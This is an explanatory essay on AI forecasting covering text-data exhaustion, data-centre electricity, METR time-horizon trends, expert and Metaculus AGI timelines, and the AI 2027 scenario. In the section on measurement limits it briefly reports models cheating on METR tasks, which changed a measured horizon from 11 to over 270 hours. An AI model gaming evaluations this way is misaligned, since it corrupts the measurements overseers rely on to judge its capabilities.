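*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) moved the date to 2028.

| Forecast | Median date | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, from past growth in datasets | Mid-2024 | 90%: mid-2023 to late 2025 |
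| 2022, from expected growth in compute | Early 2024 | 90%: early 2023 to early 2025 |
| 2024, both methods combined | 2028 | 80%: 2026 to 2032 |

The 2024 model compares the supply of public text with the size of training datasets. It measures both in tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes. Supply is

pages on the indexed web × bytes per page × tokens per byte × (1 + g)^n,

where g is the yearly growth of the web, between 0 and 10%, and n is the number of years ahead. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index holds around 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of text on each and one token for every four bytes. Their simulation gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They then assumed that only 10 to 40% of this text is good enough to use, and that training on the same text several times is worth as much as having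 three to five times more of it. The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

For demand, they used two methods. One continues the past growth in dataset size, about 2.4-fold a year. The other starts from a forecast of training compute, C. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and a given amount of compute works best with around 20 tokens per parameter, so the dataset has

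D = √(20 × C / 6)

tokens. A hundredfold increase in compute therefore requires only ten times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues gave the two resulting distributions equal weight. The weights are a judgement, but combining whole distributions kept the disagreement between the methods, which Kumar and Manning's average growth rate did not.

The median of 2028 is easy to reproduce. The largest datasets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and at 2.4x a year they would grow thirtyfold in 3.9 years. The interval can be a few years wide even though the stock is poorly known, because demand grows so fast that even a large error in the stock has a modest effect on the date. If the stock were ten times larger, it would last only another 2.6 years.

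The 2022 forecast failed because it treated as fixed its assumption that high-quality text was about half filtered web pages and half books, scientific papers and similar sources, which came to about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then showed that carefully filtered web text could work better than such collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Research also showed that models could learn from the same text several times, which raised it another two to five times. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, these two changes together delay the date by 2.6 to 3.7 years. The new median is well outside both of the old 90% intervals.

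In a summary posted by Epoch, the 2022 team had called their assumptions unrealistic and warned that uncertainty about the model was very high. But a reader who saw only the dates would have thought exhaustion before 2026 almost certain. The 2024 interval also depends on the assumption that developers choose the mix of model size and text that gives the best performance for the compute. But developers often train smaller models on more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. If they gave the largest models five times as many tokens per parameter, the stock would run out in 2027, and at 100 times as many it would have run out in 2025.

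Reasoning training has since weakened the link between compute and text. Models attempt problems and developers reward successful attempts, so this training can use a great deal of compute without a matching increase in human writing. The pause in pretraining also delays the date when text runs out. In the 2024 forecast, this happens when training runs reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times Grok 4's compute. If pretraining reaches only 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027 and then grows fivefold a year, it will reach that level in about 2029, which is still inside the forecast's 80% interval.

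It is harder to say whether synthetic data, meaning text that AI models generate, counts as part of the stock. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues considered the evidence mixed. Synthetic data worked well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but training models repeatedly on their own output could make that output less varied and less realistic. In February 2026, NVIDIA researcher Eric Tramel taught students at Berkeley how developers use synthetic data in pretraining. The outline of *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026) includes expanding existing data with models and generating examples of code and reasoning. This shows that the technique has become part of ordinary practice, but not how much human text it can replace.

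Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that a shortage of text was unlikely to limit AI before 2030, and that power and chip manufacturing were more likely to. The date when text runs out therefore matters less than it seemed to in 2022, and it is more useful to forecast whether a shortage will slow AI down. In 2022, the team put the chance of a significant slowdown by 2040 at about 20%, based on a poll of some Epoch staff. This estimate had less data behind it than the forecasts of when text would run out, but it was more relevant to planners.

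### Electricity for data centres

Most of the electricity forecasts are scenarios without stated probabilities, but they contain judgements about likelihood all the same.

| Forecast | Electricity use in 2030 | How likelihood enters |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, world | 945 TWh in the Base Case | One case is called the base; the others have no probabilities |
| EPRI, United States | 380 to 790 TWh | The authors choose what share of planned projects will open |
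| Smith and colleagues, United States | 521 to 843 TWh | The authors call the combined extremes unlikely |
| Chen and colleagues, six companies | 239 to 295 TWh | The cases are called conservative, neutral and optimistic |

EPRI's medium scenario assumes that certain shares of the planned projects will open, which is close to assigning them probabilities. If a planner treats each share as the chance that a project opens, the scenario's total is an expected value. To calculate a range, the planner also needs to account for the correlation between projects, because they face common risks. If funding becomes scarce, developers may cancel many projects at once. Errors in fertility forecasts for neighbouring countries are correlated in the same way.

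Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, used language models to search company reports, policy documents and news for signs of where Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple will build. They then assumed that the companies' sites would expand by 15%, 25% or 35% a year. If electricity use grew at those rates from the 118 TWh of 2024, it would reach 273 to 714 TWh in 2030. Their published range is narrower, at 239 to 295 TWh, because they combine the expansion rates with each company's projected share of AI work. That range implies growth of about 13 to 17% a year.

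That range is much narrower than the ranges for the whole United States, with its top only 23% above its bottom. The regional charts also show the differences between scenarios as error bars, which readers usually associate with statistical uncertainty. The study assigns no probabilities to the three growth rates, so the bars show only how much the results change when one assumption changes.

The study is more useful for showing where demand will be. Fewer than ten regions account for almost two-thirds of it. On the study's index, data-centre demand is nearly half of generating capacity in Ireland but less than a tenth in Texas. Local demand could differ by up to 30% between scenarios, more than the companies' total demand does. Lower demand in Oregon won't help a planner in Virginia who has built too little, so local planners need wider ranges than a national or global forecast suggests.

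Only one year of measured use is available to check the IEA's current cases, and as with the UN's population variants, one year is too short to tell them apart. Chen and colleagues quote the IEA's estimate of 415 TWh for 2024, and the agency has reported 17% growth for 2025, which implies about 486 TWh. The Base Case needs average growth of 14.7% a year from 2024 to reach 945 TWh in 2030, so demand is slightly ahead of that pace. Headwinds needs only 4.9% a year to reach about 700 TWh in 2035. The 2025 growth makes Headwinds look less likely but doesn't rule it out, since growth of 3.7% a year after 2025 would still lead there.

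Epoch AI has used several formats for forecasts of individual training sites, including single figures. In 2025 it extrapolated from past trends that the leading AI supercomputer would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts by June 2030, as PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI now knows of has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. The capacity of the largest site would have to grow about 75% a year from September 2026 to reach 9 gigawatts by June 2030.

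Epoch AI's separate forecast of the power needed for the largest training run gives the 10th and 90th percentiles. Epoch AI did not model supply limits in detail, and says that growth near the top of the range may not be feasible. The percentiles therefore describe how much power developers would want if trends continued, which makes the forecast a projection even though it gives probabilities. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, states this condition explicitly by examining what would happen "if scaling persists".

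### Where past errors can supply intervals

The rule that gave the range of six observations a 71% chance of containing the next one also determines how many past errors a forecaster needs. If past errors are independent and come from the same distribution as the next one, the range of n errors contains the next with probability (n − 1) / (n + 1), so an 80% interval requires nine errors and a 90% interval requires 19. Assuming a shape for the distribution, as Kaack and colleagues did with US energy forecasts, reduces the number required, but nobody can test that assumption with so little data.

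Training compute comes closest to having enough past data to test probability intervals. Using Epoch AI's records since 2010, a researcher could run about 15 separate tests of a one-year forecast by calculating the errors that simple extrapolation would have made. But the records contain only three or four separate four-year periods, enough for a 50% or 60% interval. Even one-year intervals will become harder to check if developers keep withholding the size of their largest training runs.

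New figures for data-centre electricity use come out every year, so forecasters can build rough intervals for one or two years ahead from the past errors of simple extrapolations. Those intervals should be wider than the past errors suggest, because demand grew more slowly before the AI boom. The IEA's current cases can be checked against only one year's figure so far, which is not enough to estimate the typical error of the agency's forecasts. Chip sales are reported every quarter, but a single shortage can affect several quarters, so four results in a year provide much less evidence than four independent tests.

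The other two forecasts don't have usable track records. The model-count forecasts have at most one or two yearly outcomes, and the counts are almost as uncertain as the forecasts. Estimates of the stock of text can only be compared with later estimates. They rose from about 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens in two years, so an interval around the first estimate would have had to extend to about 30 times that estimate to include the second.

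## Forecasts of AI capability and arrival dates

AI capability has no natural unit, unlike training compute, text and electricity, so forecasters must first choose how to measure it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of capability has equal units like the degrees on a thermometer. A test score can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. Some forecasters measure the length of the tasks that models can complete and extend the trend. Others ask people when AI will reach a named milestone.

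### How METR fits its trend

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 software and research tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks to establish how long each one takes, and the researchers estimated the time for 21 others. Each AI model then made about eight attempts at every task. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

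P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

Readers can easily overrate a model with a long 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and the gap is fivefold, it completes 80% of tasks that take a person 24 minutes and 20% of those that take ten hours. It fails about one in 17 of those that take five minutes.

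The researchers then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date. The horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, drawing 10,000 new samples from their own data and refitting the line to each. For each sample, they drew groups of related tasks, then tasks within the groups, then attempts at each task.

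The interval therefore shows how much the growth rate depends on which tasks and attempts happened to be in the study. The horizons of individual models are much less certain than the growth rate, but the models share most of the error. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, which moves the whole line up without changing its slope.

The original analysis also treated the human task times as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added the uncertainty in those times, which widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. At 207 days per doubling, that would move a forecast date by about eight months in either direction.

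### The doubt outside the interval

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of 167 hours, or one working month. Their 80% interval for when AI will reach that horizon runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030, although their introduction gives the end as mid-2031. They say the interval leaves out most of their uncertainty, which comes from future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work.

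The estimated doubling time depends heavily on which years a forecaster uses. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put it at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. METR's revised figures of January 2026 were 89 days for the period since 2024 and 196 days for the period since 2019.

In May 2026, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours. From 16 hours, a horizon of one working month (167 hours) is log₂(167 / 16), or about 3.4, doublings away.

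| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | About 300 days |
| 4 months | Several estimates from 2026 | About 410 days |
| 196 days | METR's trend since 2019 | About 665 days |

The first and last rows differ by a year. Bootstrapping can't show which row to use, because it measures the noise around a trend that someone has already chosen. A forecaster could include this difference by weighting the rows and combining them, as Villalobos and colleagues did for text.

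The 2025 forecast already looks too slow. METR updated its chart in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week. The reported doubling time is 3.6 months. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, so the horizon had to double about every 113 days to reach 40 hours by September 2026, when Astra came out. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between those dates, but 113 days is far below the interval of 166 to 240 days. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month in about April 2027, more than a year before the 80% interval begins.

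The 95% interval measured only average past growth, as Epoch AI's interval for training compute did, and it could still be right about that. Kwa and colleagues had also calculated that the trend of 2024 and 2025 would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026. They had little confidence in this forecast because it was based on only seven models, but so far it has been more accurate than their main one.

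Forecasts of a slowdown have not yet proved accurate either. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year. It forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets. The rate reported in November was the same, a doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not yet begun.

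### When the yardstick wears out

Longer horizons are also harder to measure. In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The next month, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and obtained a horizon of 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. With a doubling every four months, a model at 11 hours would reach a one-month horizon in 16 months and a model at 71 hours would reach it in five, while a model at 270 hours has already passed it. The scoring rule therefore affected the date more than the choice between the 89-day and 196-day trends.

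METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the tests that require judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, but they can't easily train it this way to choose a research direction.

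Even for ordinary software work, the "human time" a task takes depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same problems. A one-month horizon measured against contractors could therefore correspond to one to four days of a maintainer's work.

AI companies' internal results show how far test tasks can be from real ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting a curve like METR's to these points gives a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's pace, but its October level was just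 over a twentieth of a working week.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data of this kind to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations imply. The rough curves above are consistent with this, since their 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, although that infers a lot from two data points. The same company's records can therefore show rapid growth at one success rate and almost none at another, so a forecaster needs to know which success rate matters for the decision before using either growth figure.

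### If computing power grows more slowly

The trend may also depend on inputs that can't keep growing at the same rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve when developers run more experiments, which also takes compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, then

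growth rate of the horizon = c × growth rate of research compute,

where c is a constant that they estimate from OpenAI's models. If the growth rate of compute halves, a seven-month doubling time becomes 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of this reasoning on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in the horizon within the families, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The results leveled off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive.

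They then used OpenAI's spending projections, in which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. This delays a one-month horizon at 50% success from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, the delay is seven years, because the 80% horizon is further behind and more of its growth falls in the slow period. The projection follows a single path for compute and has no probability attached.

The crucial assumption is that compute, not research labour, limits progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do the research and improve their successors without needing many more chips. METR's later investigation of Anthropic is evidence against the assumption. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible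 range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

If METR is right, capability growth already no longer tracks compute growth at one company. But outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The index METR used covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Growth in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Either way, Whitfill and colleagues' main prediction is still untested, because the slowdown they describe would not begin until about 2028.

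### Asking people for a date

Forecasters who ask for dates avoid having to measure capability in hours, but they still need a definition that people can apply. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again surveyed the expert panel that Murphy and colleagues described. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Together these imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 50%), so the unconditional median is later than 2050.

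Metaculus runs two long-standing questions on when AI will pass a set of tests. In the first, a single system must pass tests that include a mathematics exam and an old video game. In the second, the tests are harder, and the AI must also direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, forecasts milestones in the automation of AI research. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI good enough that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. For research, the company would prefer a Superhuman AI Researcher alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

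| Forecaster | Milestone | Median or most likely period |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Harder tests, including the model car | October 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 |
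| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

Some of the spread comes from forecasting different milestones, because an AI that can do all of a company's research may still be unable to outperform most lawyers or assemble a model car. But people also give very different answers to questions that mean nearly the same thing. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for the automation of every occupation. If machines can do every task, they can do the tasks in every occupation, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. This inconsistency supports the view of Sarma and colleagues at RAND that predicted arrival dates are weak signals.

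Forecasters have also revised their dates substantially. Over about five years, the average Metaculus forecast of the time remaining until AGI fell from around 50 years to around five. The researchers in Grace's surveys moved the first of their two dates from 2060 to 2047 in one year. A calibrated forecaster can make large revisions, but shouldn't be able to predict their direction. A long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that forecasters are reacting too slowly to the evidence.

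Few of these forecasts have resolved. In the 2022 tournament that Convergence Analysis cites, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. One event can't show whether forecasters are well calibrated, but the Forecasting Research Institute has since said that benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

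Other forecasters have overestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments that the time horizon might reach eight hours by August 2025, but it did not.

Before these surveys and trends, the best-known quantitative forecast was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, which used biological anchors. Cotra compared the compute needed to train a transformative AI with several biological quantities, from about 10²⁴ FLOP for the brain activity in one human upbringing to about 10⁴¹ for all of evolution. She weighted the anchors by judgement and combined them with forecasts of chip prices and spending. The median arrival date was around 2050, and she moved it to 2040 two years later. The method's assumptions were explicit, but the anchors were 17 orders of magnitude apart, so the result depended heavily on the weights.

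### Progress that feeds on itself

METR's investigation of Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that the report implied AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, they had published probability distributions for this speed-up, and even the distribution with the fastest progress put the chance of one that large by November below 4%. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year.

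When a measurement shows an outcome that a forecaster gave a 4% chance, the forecaster may have been unlucky, the model may be wrong, or the measurement may be mistaken. Suppose METR would report a speed-up this large 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After seeing such a report, someone who fully trusted the 4% should think the speed-up is only 20% likely to be real, because (0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.2. Anyone who gave it a higher probability would have to doubt the model. Lifland and colleagues do doubt it, and discuss several possible reasons why it was wrong without settling on one.

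The new forecast comes partly from filtering the old model's simulated futures to keep only those with a speed-up of about 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the forecast later, because that implies slower growth than most of the remaining futures had.

Sanderson and colleagues sorted simulated population paths in much the same way. But the filtered AI forecast relies on a part of the model's distribution with very low probability, where the model's assumptions have been tested least.

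Lifland and colleagues compared the result with simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use Anthropic's data or staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them. Overall, Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

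Others read the same evidence more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and notes that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can greatly change the date.

The AI Futures Project's forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If governments or companies do, perhaps because of forecasts like this one, nobody will be able to score the forecast for accuracy.

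### *AI 2027* and its authors' own forecasts

*AI 2027* describes how AI might advance from 2025 through 2027, including the automation of coding and then the creation of superintelligence. Many readers took the year in the title as the authors' prediction, but when they published it in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the main milestone was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They kept 2027 because it had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, changing the dates in a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work, and his co-authors considered the year plausible.

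A scenario can place an event in its most likely year and still be earlier than its author's median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to 2027, 18% to 2028, 14% to 2029 and smaller chances to each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the event has an 80% chance of happening later, and the median is 2029. The distribution Kokotajlo published in early 2026, for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, had this shape. It peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050.

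Delays are one reason for the long tail. If a path has five steps and each has an 80% chance of finishing on time, all five finish on time in only 33% of cases. The arrival date in a narrative where every step goes as expected will therefore usually be too early, even if each step is realistic.

The AI Futures Project says that the last point in its scenario that feels close to a robust prediction is April 2027, when a company has just built a superhuman coder. After that, the scenario depends on how governments respond.

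In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a detailed critique of the timelines model behind the scenario. Part of the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 40), so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date.

A forecast of this kind depends surprisingly little on how capable AI is today. Suppose the target is a horizon of 20,000 hours, or about ten years of work:

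| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 41 months | 26 months |
| 1 hour | 57 months | 31 months |

Starting with a horizon 16 times shorter adds 16 months to the first forecast but only about five to the second. titotal argued that neither METR's data nor the authors' reasoning justified such a curve. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to correct errors in the model, but defended accelerating growth, arguing that an AI that could do anything a person can would have no longest task, so the horizon has to grow without limit at some point. Kwa and colleagues make a similar observation about AGI. The argument supports some acceleration eventually, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has started or that 10% is the right figure.

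Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now rely less on the horizon and prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, said the horizon had huge weaknesses as an anchor. Nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and experts disagree strongly about how far growth will accelerate.

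*AI 2027* also contains numbers that people can check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its figures for 2025 with what happened and expressed each difference as a rate of progress relative to the scenario. They judged that, overall, the quantitative measures had progressed about 65% as fast as in the scenario and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. By July 2026, new data had raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

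At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027. At 75%, counting from April 2025, it would run from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they averaged the grades. Even in the original grading, the mean was 75% and the median 84% when each prediction was counted separately instead of grouped by category.

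Lifland and colleagues calculated that by November the AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario, even though measured capabilities had been behind it. Readers can't get this kind of information from a single arrival date. In the scenario, the speed-up was supposed to result from those capabilities, so the mismatch also shows how loosely the parts of a narrative can be connected in reality.

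Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote in 2021. He correctly predicted that chatbots would spread, that models would reason in writing before answering, and that they would use more computing power when answering. The AI Futures Project says the scenario held up well. Some advances came sooner than he predicted. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

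The 2021 scenario is evidence of forecasting skill because it appeared before ChatGPT existed. But it gave no probabilities, and people singled it out after much of it had come true, as they did with Shell's oil scenarios. Judging how often detailed scenarios turn out to be accurate would require collecting all the AI scenarios from 2021, including the forgotten ones.

### The case for broad timelines

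Some forecasters think almost everyone should hold a wide distribution over arrival dates instead of arguing for short or long timelines. Well-informed people disagree by decades, so anyone with a narrow range must assume that many equally capable people are wrong. The best-known forecasters have wide distributions themselves. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's implied a 28% chance of transformative AI during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be unprepared in almost two cases out of three.

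Advocates of broad timelines also object to single dates because listeners take "2030" to mean something like 2029 to 2031. If the year passes without incident, people may dismiss both the forecaster and the warning. The advocates want governments to prepare for an early arrival now, because the uncertainty may not resolve until the event is close. They also defend work that takes years to produce results. A five-year project keeps about 80% of its expected value if there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives before it is finished.

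One objection is that some arrival years matter more than others. People may have more influence if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will be working on the problem and the world will look more like the one they know. Work aimed at an early arrival is also often useful if AI arrives late, while the reverse is less often true. Someone could therefore accept a wide distribution of arrival dates and still concentrate on the next few years.

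A second objection is that the milestone can be ambiguous. One version of the argument defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. These could happen many years apart, so part of the width of a distribution over arrival dates comes from uncertainty about which milestone is meant. No evidence about AI will remove that uncertainty.

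The interval score penalizes width as well as misses. One advocate's 80% interval runs from three to 100 years, while Kokotajlo's in early 2026 ran from about one to 25. Ignoring differences in their definitions, the wider interval scores better only if AI takes more than about 32 years to arrive. For any earlier date, the penalty for its extra 73 years of width is larger than the narrower interval's penalty for missing. Disagreement among experts is a good reason to widen an interval, but it doesn't show by how much, and forecasters of arrival dates have almost no past errors from which to work that out.

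## Which format leads to better decisions

The width of an interval has practical consequences when someone has to build to it. Suppose a planner must decide how many gigawatts of power supply to build for a region's data centres in 2030. Each idle gigawatt costs 1 unit of money, and each missing gigawatt costs 3. (These numbers are illustrative.)

### One decision, worked both ways

A forecaster gives the planner three scenarios without probabilities, in which demand is 5, 10 or 20 GW. One common rule for this situation is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the extra cost of a choice compared with the best choice for the demand that occurs. Here the best choice is always to match demand exactly, which costs nothing, so regret is just the cost of idle or missing capacity. If the planner builds q GW, with q between 5 and 20, the regret is

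q − 5 if demand is 5 GW, and 3 × (20 − q) if demand is 20 GW.

Building more increases the regret if demand is 5 GW and reduces it if demand is 20 GW, so the maximum regret is lowest where the two regrets are equal. Setting q − 5 = 60 − 3q gives q = 16.25 GW. The regret is then 11.25 if demand is 5 or 20 GW, and 6.25 if demand is 10 GW.

Suppose the forecaster instead gives a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of demand is normally distributed, with a median of 10 GW and an 80% interval of 5 to 20 GW. Since a missing gigawatt costs three times as much as an idle one, the planner minimises expected cost by building to the 75th percentile, where the last unit has a one-in-four chance of being needed.

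The top of an 80% interval is the 90th percentile, which is 1.282 standard deviations above the median. On the logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is therefore ln(20/10) / 1.282, or 0.541. The 75th percentile is 0.674 standard deviations above the median, which gives

10 × e^(0.674 × 0.541) = 14.4 GW.

But the forecaster may be overconfident. If the range from 5 to 20 GW really contains only 50% of outcomes, 20 GW is the 75th percentile, and the planner should build almost 40% more than the published interval implies.

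| Capacity built | Expected cost if 5–20 GW contains 80% of outcomes | Expected cost if it contains 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 11.1 | 30.6 |
| 14.4 GW | 9.1 | 27.5 |
| 16.25 GW | 9.4 | 26.8 |
| 20 GW | 11.0 | 26.3 |

Overconfidence greatly changes which capacity looks best, but mistakenly building 14.4 GW adds only about 4% to the expected cost, because costs change slowly near their minimum. The larger problem is that the planner budgets too little. A planner who trusts the interval expects to lose 9.1 units on average but should expect to lose 27.5, mostly from shortages when demand is far above 20 GW.

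The regret rule needs no probabilities, and its cost is within 3% of the minimum in both columns. But that result depends largely on the forecaster's choice of highest scenario. The rule's answer is (lowest + 3 × highest) / 4, so the 10 GW scenario has no effect on it, and each extra gigawatt in the highest scenario adds 0.75 GW to the plan. If the forecaster had chosen 30 GW as the highest scenario, the planner would have built 23.75 GW. With a calibrated forecast, that costs 50% more than the best choice.

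Even rough odds on the scenarios would help the planner. If demand can only be 5, 10 or 20 GW, the planner minimises expected cost by building 20 GW when demand of 20 GW has more than a 25% chance, 5 GW when demand of 5 GW has more than a 75% chance, and 10 GW otherwise.

### How people use intervals

*The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* (Savelli and Joslyn, 2013) reports three experiments in which participants used weather forecasts to estimate temperatures and decide whether to take precautions. Some saw a single predicted temperature, while others saw a range with a stated probability. Those who saw the range were more decisive and better at recognising unreliable forecasts. They also expected a narrower range of outcomes, which suggests that people who see only a single number imagine more uncertainty than the forecast has.

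*Probabilistic Interval Forecasts* (Grounds, Joslyn and Otsuka, 2017) found that the benefit extends beyond students to a wide group of users, whatever their education.

People still misread intervals. Joslyn and Savelli, in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, report that some users don't realise a graphic shows uncertainty. Grounds and colleagues found that this mistake disappeared when they removed the graphic. Their participants also gave probabilities for different outcomes that added up to more than 100%, but this error had no consistent relationship with the quality of their decisions.

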